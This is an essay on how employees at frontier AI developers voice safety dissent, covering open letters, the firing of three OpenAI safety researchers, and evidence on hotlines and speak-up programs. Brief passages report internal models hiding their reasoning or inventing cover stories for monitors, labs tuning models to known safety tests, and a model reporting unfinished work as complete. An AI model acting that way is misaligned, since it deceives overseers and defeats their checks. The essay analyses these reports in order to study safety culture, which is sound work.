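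In early 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Google and OpenAI employees published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same uses. The Decoder reported 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The letter soon had more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10. The Decoder also described a separate letter from more than 100 Google AI employees to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

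The number of signatures would grow like that if people were waiting for others to sign first, but also if news of the letter took a few days to spread. About half the early signatories withheld their names. An anonymous signature is less risky for the signer and still raises the count that cautious colleagues are watching.

OpenAI nevertheless signed a Pentagon contract. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, staff objected, and the head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, left over the controversy. Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The staff objections may have contributed to that concession, though the boycott probably did too.

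Google then agreed to similar terms. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the agreement "shameful" and said he had spent two months trying to prevent it. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

Changed circumstances are part of the explanation. In 2018 Google could drop a contract and lose mainly the revenue. By 2026 several competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing them. Layoffs had also made it harder for staff to threaten to leave.

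Google had also made it harder for employees to find out what their colleagues thought. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said some colleagues didn't know the 2026 letter existed. In Granovetter's model, someone who would sign only after ten others had signed won't do so if they can't see those signatures. A company can therefore weaken a protest without persuading or punishing anyone, and its managers may then sincerely believe that few people objected.

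### Did 97 percent of OpenAI support Sam Altman?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees responded with a letter threatening to quit and join him at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reported more than 500 signatures. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

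Ilya Sutskever's signature is the best reason not to treat that number as a vote of confidence. He had helped fire Altman and had written a memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying". At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He called his change of side a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt (quoted in The Journal, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*). Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

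Sutskever signed the letter despite serious doubts about Altman. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had refused to sign "despite pressure to do so". He agreed with one of the letter's main demands, thinking that the directors probably should resign because they had lost the employees' trust. But he refused partly because the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them.

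Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares to investors at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI, and Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. An employee expecting to sell $1 million of shares had a strong reason to sign, whatever she thought of him. Wccftech, relaying a Business Insider report, wrote that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, that most staff did not want to work there, and that some had felt pressure to sign.

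Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that employees heard they had only two options: Altman could return at once with a board of his choosing, or the company would collapse. By her account, some wanted to protect the share sale, while others loved their team or feared for their jobs. She also said many people were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, and that they found it very hard to disagree when colleagues began calling for his return.

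Toner has an obvious interest in this explanation, since it makes the revolt look less like a judgment on her decision. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Even if the reports were accurate, people who think their friend was fired unfairly will naturally ask others for support. The trial didn't settle the matter. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

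Employees had good reasons to support the letter sincerely. The board had removed the head of a very successful company without clearly explaining why, and employees could reasonably fear that its directors would ruin years of work. The signatories complained that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". People who cared about the mission could think firing Altman endangered it, just as the directors thought keeping him did. Aschenbrenner's remark that the board had lost the staff's trust is useful evidence because he resisted the letter himself.

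Most OpenAI employees probably did want Altman back, given the choice they thought they faced, but their letter is much weaker evidence that they trusted him, or that they would have chosen him if the company would have survived either way. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if non-signers suffered for it, many people probably signed to protect themselves, so the claim of 95 percent approval means nothing. This overstates the effect of pressure, which could turn a large majority into a near-unanimous one but is unlikely to explain hundreds of signatures within a day from people whom other companies were eager to hire.

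The letter also gave employees no way to record reservations, since they could only sign it or not. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was worried because the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. An employee who shared that worry could still have signed the letter.

By Monday night, 747 employees had signed the letter and only 23 had not. If managers had wanted to punish five of those 23, each would have faced a risk of more than 20 percent. If they had wanted to punish five of the signers, each signer's risk would have been under 1 percent. Nobody has shown that OpenAI punished anyone for not signing. According to Aschenbrenner, the two most senior people who did not sign were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, and both had left by June 2024. By then OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner. He said that a company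 lawyer had asked him before the firing what he had been doing during the board crisis, while OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking. People who dislike a company's direction are more likely both to refuse to sign such a letter and to leave, so the departures alone do not prove retaliation. But the remaining staff could not easily tell whether it was retaliation either, and some may have concluded that it was wiser to sign the next letter.

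### Thirteen people and a right to warn

Seven months later, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to accept four principles:

- No agreements that stop people from criticizing a company over risks, and no loss of vested shares for doing so.
- A verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
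- A culture in which staff may raise concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Most of the signatories came from OpenAI, and all four of its current employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones. The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nanda wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about and had signed partly to show that the demands weren't only about OpenAI.

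OpenAI replied that employees could already raise concerns through an anonymous integrity hotline, office hours with leaders, question sessions with the board, and a new Safety and Security Committee, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. It also said it had to protect its technology from malicious actors and rival countries. OpenAI had dropped its standard ban on criticism by former employees the month before the letter, so the letter did not cause that change.

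Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, agreed that some protection for whistleblowers made sense but called the fourth principle "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He also thought researchers had always been free to discuss catastrophic risk in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. This is a fair objection, although the signatories did say that people should use internal channels first once adequate ones existed. It also makes the small number of signatures harder to interpret. Some colleagues may have been afraid to sign, while others may have agreed with three principles but rejected the fourth, or been satisfied with the hotline.

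When signatures are anonymous, the engineer also can't tell which of her colleagues signed. She might take comfort from learning that four people at her company share her concerns, but she can't ask any of them to come to Thursday's meeting.

At OpenAI, 747 people signed the 2023 letter supporting the chief executive, but only four current employees signed the letter criticizing how companies like OpenAI treated dissent. The letters' demands were too different for this to prove that power made the difference. Still, the 2023 letter is limited evidence that OpenAI's staff are outspoken, because the people who signed it were siding with their chief executive.

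### A letter the bosses signed

Senior leaders also signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it. Signing therefore took little courage at those two companies, and a junior employee at Anthropic might even have wondered how not signing would look.

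Signatures from Meta and Google employees may be slightly better evidence of independence. Meta declined to comment on the letter and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles. But vice presidents at both companies had signed, so their staff were not clearly defying management either.

The 1,171 signatories were also a small share of the employees at their companies. If they had all worked at Anthropic, they would have been about 22 percent of its roughly 5,300 employees, but they were spread across several companies, including Google and Meta, which are far larger.

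The signatories wanted the government to help develop ways to slow AI down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Turning to government makes sense if competition discourages companies from slowing down alone. But it meant the signatories demanded nothing of their employers, who could endorse the letter and keep releasing new models without contradicting themselves.

The statement is therefore good evidence of voice but poor evidence of dissent, if dissent means opposing people with power over one's job. On Project Maven, Google's managers had to give up a contract. In 2024, the signatories wanted companies to give up some control over their secrets. In July 2026, employees and executives agreed, and both asked somebody else to act.

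Such a letter can still be useful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another developer, Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that the organizers of a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI had the same aim in 2023, and that they thought people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. After Amodei has signed a letter about losing control of AI, a manager at Anthropic can't easily dismiss an engineer as a crank for mentioning it. But the engineer can't tell from the letter whether the other people in her meeting have doubts about this particular model.

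The statement also hides large differences among its signatories. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with the technology. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved, which goes further than the statement. Mild wording attracts more signatories, but readers can then infer less from each signature about what the person wants.

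Staff could learn more if the same people circulated a letter with a harder request, such as asking their own employers to delay the next major model by a month. If another thousand signed, executives would know that many staff were willing to oppose them openly. With only 50 signatures, executives still wouldn't know whether the others disagreed or were waiting for someone else to go first.

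## What insiders at AI developers say about raising objections

Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many employees at frontier AI developers have kept a safety concern to themselves. The direct evidence comes from people who chose to talk, mostly anonymously, and from people who had just lost their jobs. Executives could privately ask the employees who didn't sign a letter what they think.

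### What staff say anonymously

In early 2024, Gladstone AI finished a report on the security risks of AI that the US State Department had commissioned. The company had spoken with more than 200 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*). One person thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared their lab could not contain the powerful AI it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices believed the lab was adjusting models to pass safety tests whose questions it knew in advance.

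Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people expected to lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. A mission can strengthen this reason for silence, because an employee who took the job to make AI safer may keep quiet about one danger so that she can help with the next, as Hirschman's doubting officials did.

Harris described Gladstone as a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted where their organizations were heading, so satisfied employees had little reason to get in touch. Perrigo does not report how many of the 200 worked at AI developers. The report did not name the individuals or their companies, which protected the speakers but made it hard for any company to respond to a specific accusation.

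The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders with concerns, asked more directly about reporting them. In *Call on AI Companies* (2025), it reports that many of the current and former staff it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." The MBA students whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed had similar worries. Another insider knew little about the procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. This is understandable, because an employee who asks how to report a concern has half revealed that she has one. Distrust may also have had a practical basis. At OpenAI, the channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

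AIWI did not say how many interviews it conducted, and it did not count the answers. It was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so it had a reason to choose quotations that made the existing systems look bad. It did report an "okay" impression of one unnamed company. The interviews are from 2025, and The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their approach since then.

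An anonymous survey could provide the missing numbers. AIWI developed it with Coventry University and has opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from doing so, how their companies evaluate concerns and where staff can take them. AIWI promises a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

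Even a published report would not compare or rank companies, according to AIWI, and respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. To keep out impostors, the survey includes questions about trivial details that only people in the industry would know. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". These may be different kinds of data, but a nervous employee who notices the apparent contradiction might abandon the survey.

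The larger problem is who chooses to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people could take the survey and 1,000 of them, or 10 percent, have withheld a serious concern. If 100 of those 1,000 respond, along with 2 percent of everyone else, 36 percent of respondents will have withheld a concern. If only 10 of the 1,000 respond because frightened people avoid surveys, and everyone else responds at the same rate as before, the share will be 5 percent.

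### What more than two dozen people told Axios

The broadest recent account is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Staff with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

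An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited delays to a recent model's pretraining, which gave the company time to improve security.

"Many employees" is the sources' impression, and nobody has counted. Two dozen people would be about half a percent of Anthropic's staff alone, and some of Mills's sources worked at neither company. People who think the models are safe also have less reason to talk to a reporter. Still, the sources didn't all agree about what to do, which makes it less likely that they were a single faction.

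The account describes a lot of debate among staff at both companies about whether to release models and even whether to train them, which is evidence of voice. The complaint about executives concerns whether speaking up does any good. Sherf and colleagues found that the belief that it does is more closely tied to voice than psychological safety is. An employee who decides that her executives can't grasp the danger may stop trying to explain it to them.

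It would help to know whether the sources had told the executives what they told Mills. *Call on AI Companies* cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, where three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. If AI staff behave similarly, most of these concerns reached a manager. But managers may have softened them before passing them on, which would make executives seem out of touch to the staff who raised the concerns.

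### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

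A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it they denied acting outside their jobs when they dealt with other organizations. They also denied giving The Information the material for an article about a new kind of model that might be harder to monitor. Each posted a further explanation on X. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

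The table shows what the three have said about their own cases. A "safety case" is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. "Monitorability" means that people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by their account | Their defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him aloud but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies as they stood |
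| **Wang** | Co-led the safety cases program | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |
| **Balesni** | Evaluated models for misalignment and worked with other companies on monitorability | He believes it was for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and checked with his managers |

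OpenAI responded on October 9. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also denied retaliation, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face breach.

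Even if the three accounts are entirely true, they do not all support the same conclusion. Korbak's is the most worrying for anyone who works with outside evaluators, because he says OpenAI objected to such contacts. Balesni says what he believes his employer's motive was. Wang's account, taken alone, involves no safety concern. If OpenAI fired her for an accidental click that she reported within minutes, the firing was harsh but not obviously punishment for dissent. Wang does see a connection, and warned remaining staff that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

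The main disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and the company was developing its policies as the work went on. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential documents but no settled rule about what an invited auditor may see. Dated copies of the policies would do much to settle the question.

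OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It also hasn't said whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs, which would be the most useful fact to know. Retaliation would be hard to believe if colleagues with no connection to outside evaluators had lost their jobs for the same conduct. The letter mentions a rumor that the three shared a memo meant for the board, and says that OpenAI never raised this with them. OpenAI responded partly in an internal memo, so its staff may know more than the public.

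The company may have decent reasons for saying so little. Employers often keep personnel matters private, the company may face lawsuits, and describing leaked information can spread it further. Confidentiality can also serve safety. Technical staff told Gladstone in 2024 that security at many labs was too weak to stop a skilled attacker from stealing a model, so a developer that takes confidentiality seriously is doing part of what worried employees have asked for.

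OpenAI fired a top safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica in ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the radio station KFGO. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking, but he said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier. He said OpenAI told him that it fired him rather than just warning him because he had also written a memo about security.

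If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, both a violation and dissent may contribute to a dismissal. An employer can punish an employee more severely for breaking a rule because it already finds her troublesome. Nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to say whether this happened in October 2026.

### Why a dismissal matters whatever the reason

Colleagues have to decide how to behave before anyone establishes the truth, and Morrison and Milliken's model suggests they will settle on an explanation together.

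Their reasoning need not be careless. Suppose a colleague at OpenAI initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the company would fire people for working too closely with outsiders. If it would, she puts the chance of seeing dismissals like these in a given year at 50 percent. If it wouldn't, she puts it at 5 percent, since some people who work with outsiders will break serious rules. After the dismissals, her estimate should be

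(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 53%

She now thinks it more likely than not, though she may be wrong. If OpenAI then published details that were ten times as likely to exist when the violations were genuine as when they weren't, her estimate would fall back to 10 percent. A company that is telling the truth therefore harms itself by withholding the details, because its staff can't distinguish it from one that isn't.

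Even a colleague who fully believes OpenAI's explanation of the dismissals has a reason to become more cautious, because she has learned that experienced people misjudged what the rules allowed and lost their jobs, and probably their unvested shares. Suppose she exchanges information with outside evaluators 20 times a year. If each exchange has a 0.1 percent chance of turning out to break a rule, she has about a 2 percent chance of getting into trouble that year. If the dismissals convince her that the chance per exchange is 1 percent, she would put her yearly risk at about 18 percent.

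Wang's story could also discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes. If they believe that she lost her job over an error she reported at once, the next person who opens the wrong email may tell nobody.

The effect on the engineer with the odd test runs might not show up in Thursday's meeting. In September she might have asked a contact at METR whether other companies' models also report work they haven't finished, and the answer could have given her the evidence her colleagues want. In October she might decide that asking isn't worth the risk. Some of that caution is proper, because she shouldn't describe an unreleased model to an outsider without permission. But if she doesn't know what is permitted, she will probably avoid harmless conversations too. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. That clarification would help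 her even if the dismissals were fully justified.

It is less certain whether the dismissals have frightened people. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled and communicated the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", but they no longer worked there themselves and did not quote anyone who did. Mills's sources talked to a reporter seven weeks later, so fear had not silenced everyone at the two companies, but they spoke anonymously, which suggests they had some fear of their employers. Better evidence would be a count of how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators and filed internal concerns before and after October 1.

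### Employees who criticize their companies in public

Some of the best evidence against a general climate of silence comes from the dismissed researchers, who wrote that until the week of their dismissal they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly" at OpenAI. They had little reason to flatter the company, although the claim helps their argument that something had just changed. They also say that Wang coined the term "pacing" while at OpenAI, and that it became the name of the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development. They say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the statement, about a third of all signatories, and that the company endorsed it.

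Other employees have gone further than their companies did. Evan Hubinger criticized Anthropic's lack of a plan for superintelligence, Alex Turner criticized Google's Pentagon agreement, and OpenAI researchers attacked their president's political donations. Hubinger also posted in September that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Nothing in the reporting suggests that any of them lost a job for these statements, so a theory that frontier AI developers punish all criticism can't explain these cases.

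Some of this criticism was less risky than it sounds because the employees were agreeing with their leaders. Hubinger's September post quoted an essay by Dario Amodei, his own chief executive, and much of what staff say about the dangers of racing now matches what their leaders say. Turner's criticism and the dispute over donations are better tests of dissent, because Google had defended the agreement Turner criticized, and the researchers in the donations dispute opposed a named executive.

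### Who has this freedom, and to say what

The people who have criticized their employers by name are mostly researchers, and several lead teams. They are also the employees rivals most want to hire, so they risk the least by quarreling with management. Their candor is therefore poor evidence of whether a junior engineer, a recruiter or a member of the security staff feels free to object.

The available interviews can't fill this gap because Perrigo, Mills and AIWI's post don't separate junior staff from senior staff. Samuel Marks said that senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned about AI's risks. If so, they may know more, or they may just be freer to admit their concern.

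An employee whose right to stay in the country depends on her job may have to find another sponsor quickly or move her family abroad if she is fired. Widder and colleagues found that software engineers in this position felt less able to refuse unethical work. It is reasonable to expect the same at frontier AI developers, but nobody has shown it, because none of the direct evidence from those companies covers such employees separately.

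Contractors may have less formal protection as well. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that former employees and contractors had fewer reporting channels and weaker protection against retaliation than current employees. Another indicated that contractors could not use some of its channels. The companies were describing their own rules, so their answers don't show how managers treat contractors who complain.

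Employees who speak under their own names mostly offer opinions and forecasts, such as an estimate of the chance of extinction or a judgment that a contract is shameful. Specific claims about what happens inside a company have usually come from unnamed people. In 2024, one described a lab gaming its safety tests. In 2026, Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic lacks a plan is a partial exception, since it is a claim about the state of his own company's work.

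This division is partly legitimate, because a company needs to keep some facts secret, and some of them would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But it means the public hears many strong opinions from insiders and can check few of them. The engineer could probably post that AI companies are moving too fast. If she posted that her company's new model had reported unfinished work as complete in several test runs, she would be disclosing confidential test results, and her managers could fire her for that without objecting to her opinion.

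Limits on what researchers may publish can change even for work that isn't obviously secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune in 2024 that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what it considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. If he was right, a researcher could have been free to argue with colleagues about a danger but still had trouble publishing the evidence for it.

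### Comparing the companies

Most of this evidence can't be used to rank AI developers by how well they treat dissent. Gladstone and AIWI concealed which companies their sources worked for, and Mills reports fears at Anthropic and OpenAI without separating the two companies.

On the public record, OpenAI employees have more concrete reasons than Anthropic employees to be wary of sharing information with outsiders. They have seen their company fire several people who had worked on safety or raised concerns about it, and have heard those people dispute the official reasons. Accounts of resignations and internal debates at Anthropic include no comparable dismissal, and some of its senior staff have criticized the company's readiness in unusually plain terms.

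That difference is in what employees can observe, and may not reflect how managers at the two companies would respond to the same objection. Reporters have followed OpenAI's internal disputes closely since 2023, so a quiet dismissal elsewhere might never have become public. Anthropic's internal critics have also mostly agreed with their chief executive about the dangers of AI. Nobody knows how the company would treat an employee who shared documents with METR without permission, or one who publicly said that a particular model should not have been released. There is even less evidence about xAI, Microsoft and Meta.

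## What has been tried to get people to speak up, and how well it works

An AI developer that wants to hear more objections could train its managers, appoint a devil's advocate, open a hotline or promise not to retaliate. AI developers have mostly chosen hotlines and written promises. The evidence is stronger for having managers talk to each member of their team alone, which also costs less.

### Talking to people one at a time

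*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomized trial with about 1,000 teams and more than 7,000 employees at the drug maker Novartis and its Sandoz division. In the fall of 2021, emails asked some managers to hold weekly one-to-one meetings for six weeks and to ask each employee about their needs and aspirations. Other managers received the same request, but with advice to use the meetings to remove obstacles to people's work. Managers in the control group were told only that the company was studying meeting habits. The intervention was a few emails and a one-page guide, and managers could ignore both.

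Employees then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues and whether their team valued different perspectives. Compared with the control group, the meetings about needs raised the average rating by 1.8 points (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), from about 83. The meetings about obstacles raised it by 0.8 points, which could be chance. In the third of teams where employees had felt least safe, the meetings about needs added 4.4 points. In a 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues add that the meetings worked particularly well in teams with junior leaders or a majority of men.

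The meetings did not make employees feel freer to speak their minds in the company as a whole, which limits how much they would help an engineer who has to object in a release meeting full of people from other teams. The trial also measured how safe people felt, not whether they raised concerns, and only about 500 teams returned enough answers to be included in the main result. Still, even a small gain is worthwhile when it takes only a few emails. If the engineer's manager had held such a meeting on Monday, she might have told him about the odd runs.

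### Training people to speak up

Hospitals have tested many courses that teach staff to challenge colleagues, with disappointing results. Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces*, reviewed 34 studies and found that most were inconclusive. Most of those studies recorded what people thought about speaking up, or what they did in a classroom or simulation rather than around patients. O’Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, reviewed 14 studies and found mixed results and few objective measures.

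Attitudes can improve without behavior changing. In one study that O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe, interns watched videos of senior doctors describing times when they had found it hard to be assertive as interns. Interns who had seen the videos were more positive about speaking up to seniors, but they did no better in exercises that tested whether they would speak up.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* describes a randomized experiment in Boston in which 35 anesthesiologists took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and then went through a simulated operation, while 36 did the simulation first. The simulation gave them reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist. The workshop made no significant difference with any of the three, though with groups this small the researchers could have missed a modest effect. When the researchers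 asked what had held people back, one of the most common answers was uncertainty about the problem itself, which a course on how to phrase an objection does little to resolve.

Training the person who runs the meeting may be more useful. Jones and colleagues describe a project that set up staff forums at 25 medical practices so that people could raise problems safely. The forums failed at seven. In each case a leader, usually the physician or practice manager, refused to give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism, and staff stopped trying. The leaders were not assigned at random, so those practices may have had other problems too.

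Hospital training also prepares people to speak up when a patient is about to be harmed. The cancer doctors and nurses whom Schwappach and Gehring interviewed rarely raised an error later if they had missed the chance to stop it. At an AI developer, most of the useful chances to object come weeks before anyone could be hurt.

### Appointing someone to object

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its preferred option. The idea is attractive because the advocate is only doing a job, so nobody has to risk dissenting. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. A sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions, whether people knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with it, or didn't know. In an earlier study,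 a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

Devil's advocates did worse even when they were known to believe what they were saying. Perhaps listeners discount an argument once they know somebody assigned it. But this was a laboratory experiment on problem-solving, and it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissent at all.

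For a release meeting, the bigger drawback is that the advocate may not know what the silent people know. The advocate might argue that the model is too expensive to run, while the engineer who saw the false reports says nothing. A manager would do better to look for real doubts, for example by asking everyone to write down their biggest concern before the meeting.

### Hotlines, and why more reports can be good news

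*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports submitted through internal systems at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller. In an earlier version of the study, described in Stubben and Welch's CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), companies whose system use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

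As with the drug errors Edmondson studied, more reports can be a sign of candor. Suppose staff at an AI developer come across 50 serious problems in a year and report 10. The company then starts answering every report, and the next year staff come across 45 and report 27. The number of problems that managers don't know about has fallen from 40 to 18, but a board that looked only at the reports would think the company was getting worse, because reports have nearly tripled.

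The board could check by counting problems found in other ways, such as by outside testers. If reports rise while these problems become rarer, the rise is probably good news. If both rise, the models may be getting more dangerous.

These findings don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because good management might explain why some companies had both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch also found that companies with active systems tended to be more profitable, and that companies with weak governance used their systems less. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, and only 8 percent concerned workplace safety. Hotline staff who handle harassment reports well may not be able to judge an unexplained test result.

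Some hotlines barely work. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested them by contacting nearly 250 companies with four made-up cases of misconduct each. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced, and about a tenth did not respond promptly. An AI developer could test its own system the same way, with an invented report about a dangerous model.

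### How pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

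The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard.
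2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the sender to ask questions.
3. NASA sends back the part of the form that carries the sender's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and removes identifying details from the rest.
4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.
5. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and publishes lessons from the reports in a newsletter.

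People have an incentive to report, because doing so can protect them from penalties. The FAA does not use the reports to punish those who file them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot has had a clean record for the past five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. No controlled trial has tested the system, and flying has become safer for many other reasons. But NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year, so people in aviation evidently trust it.

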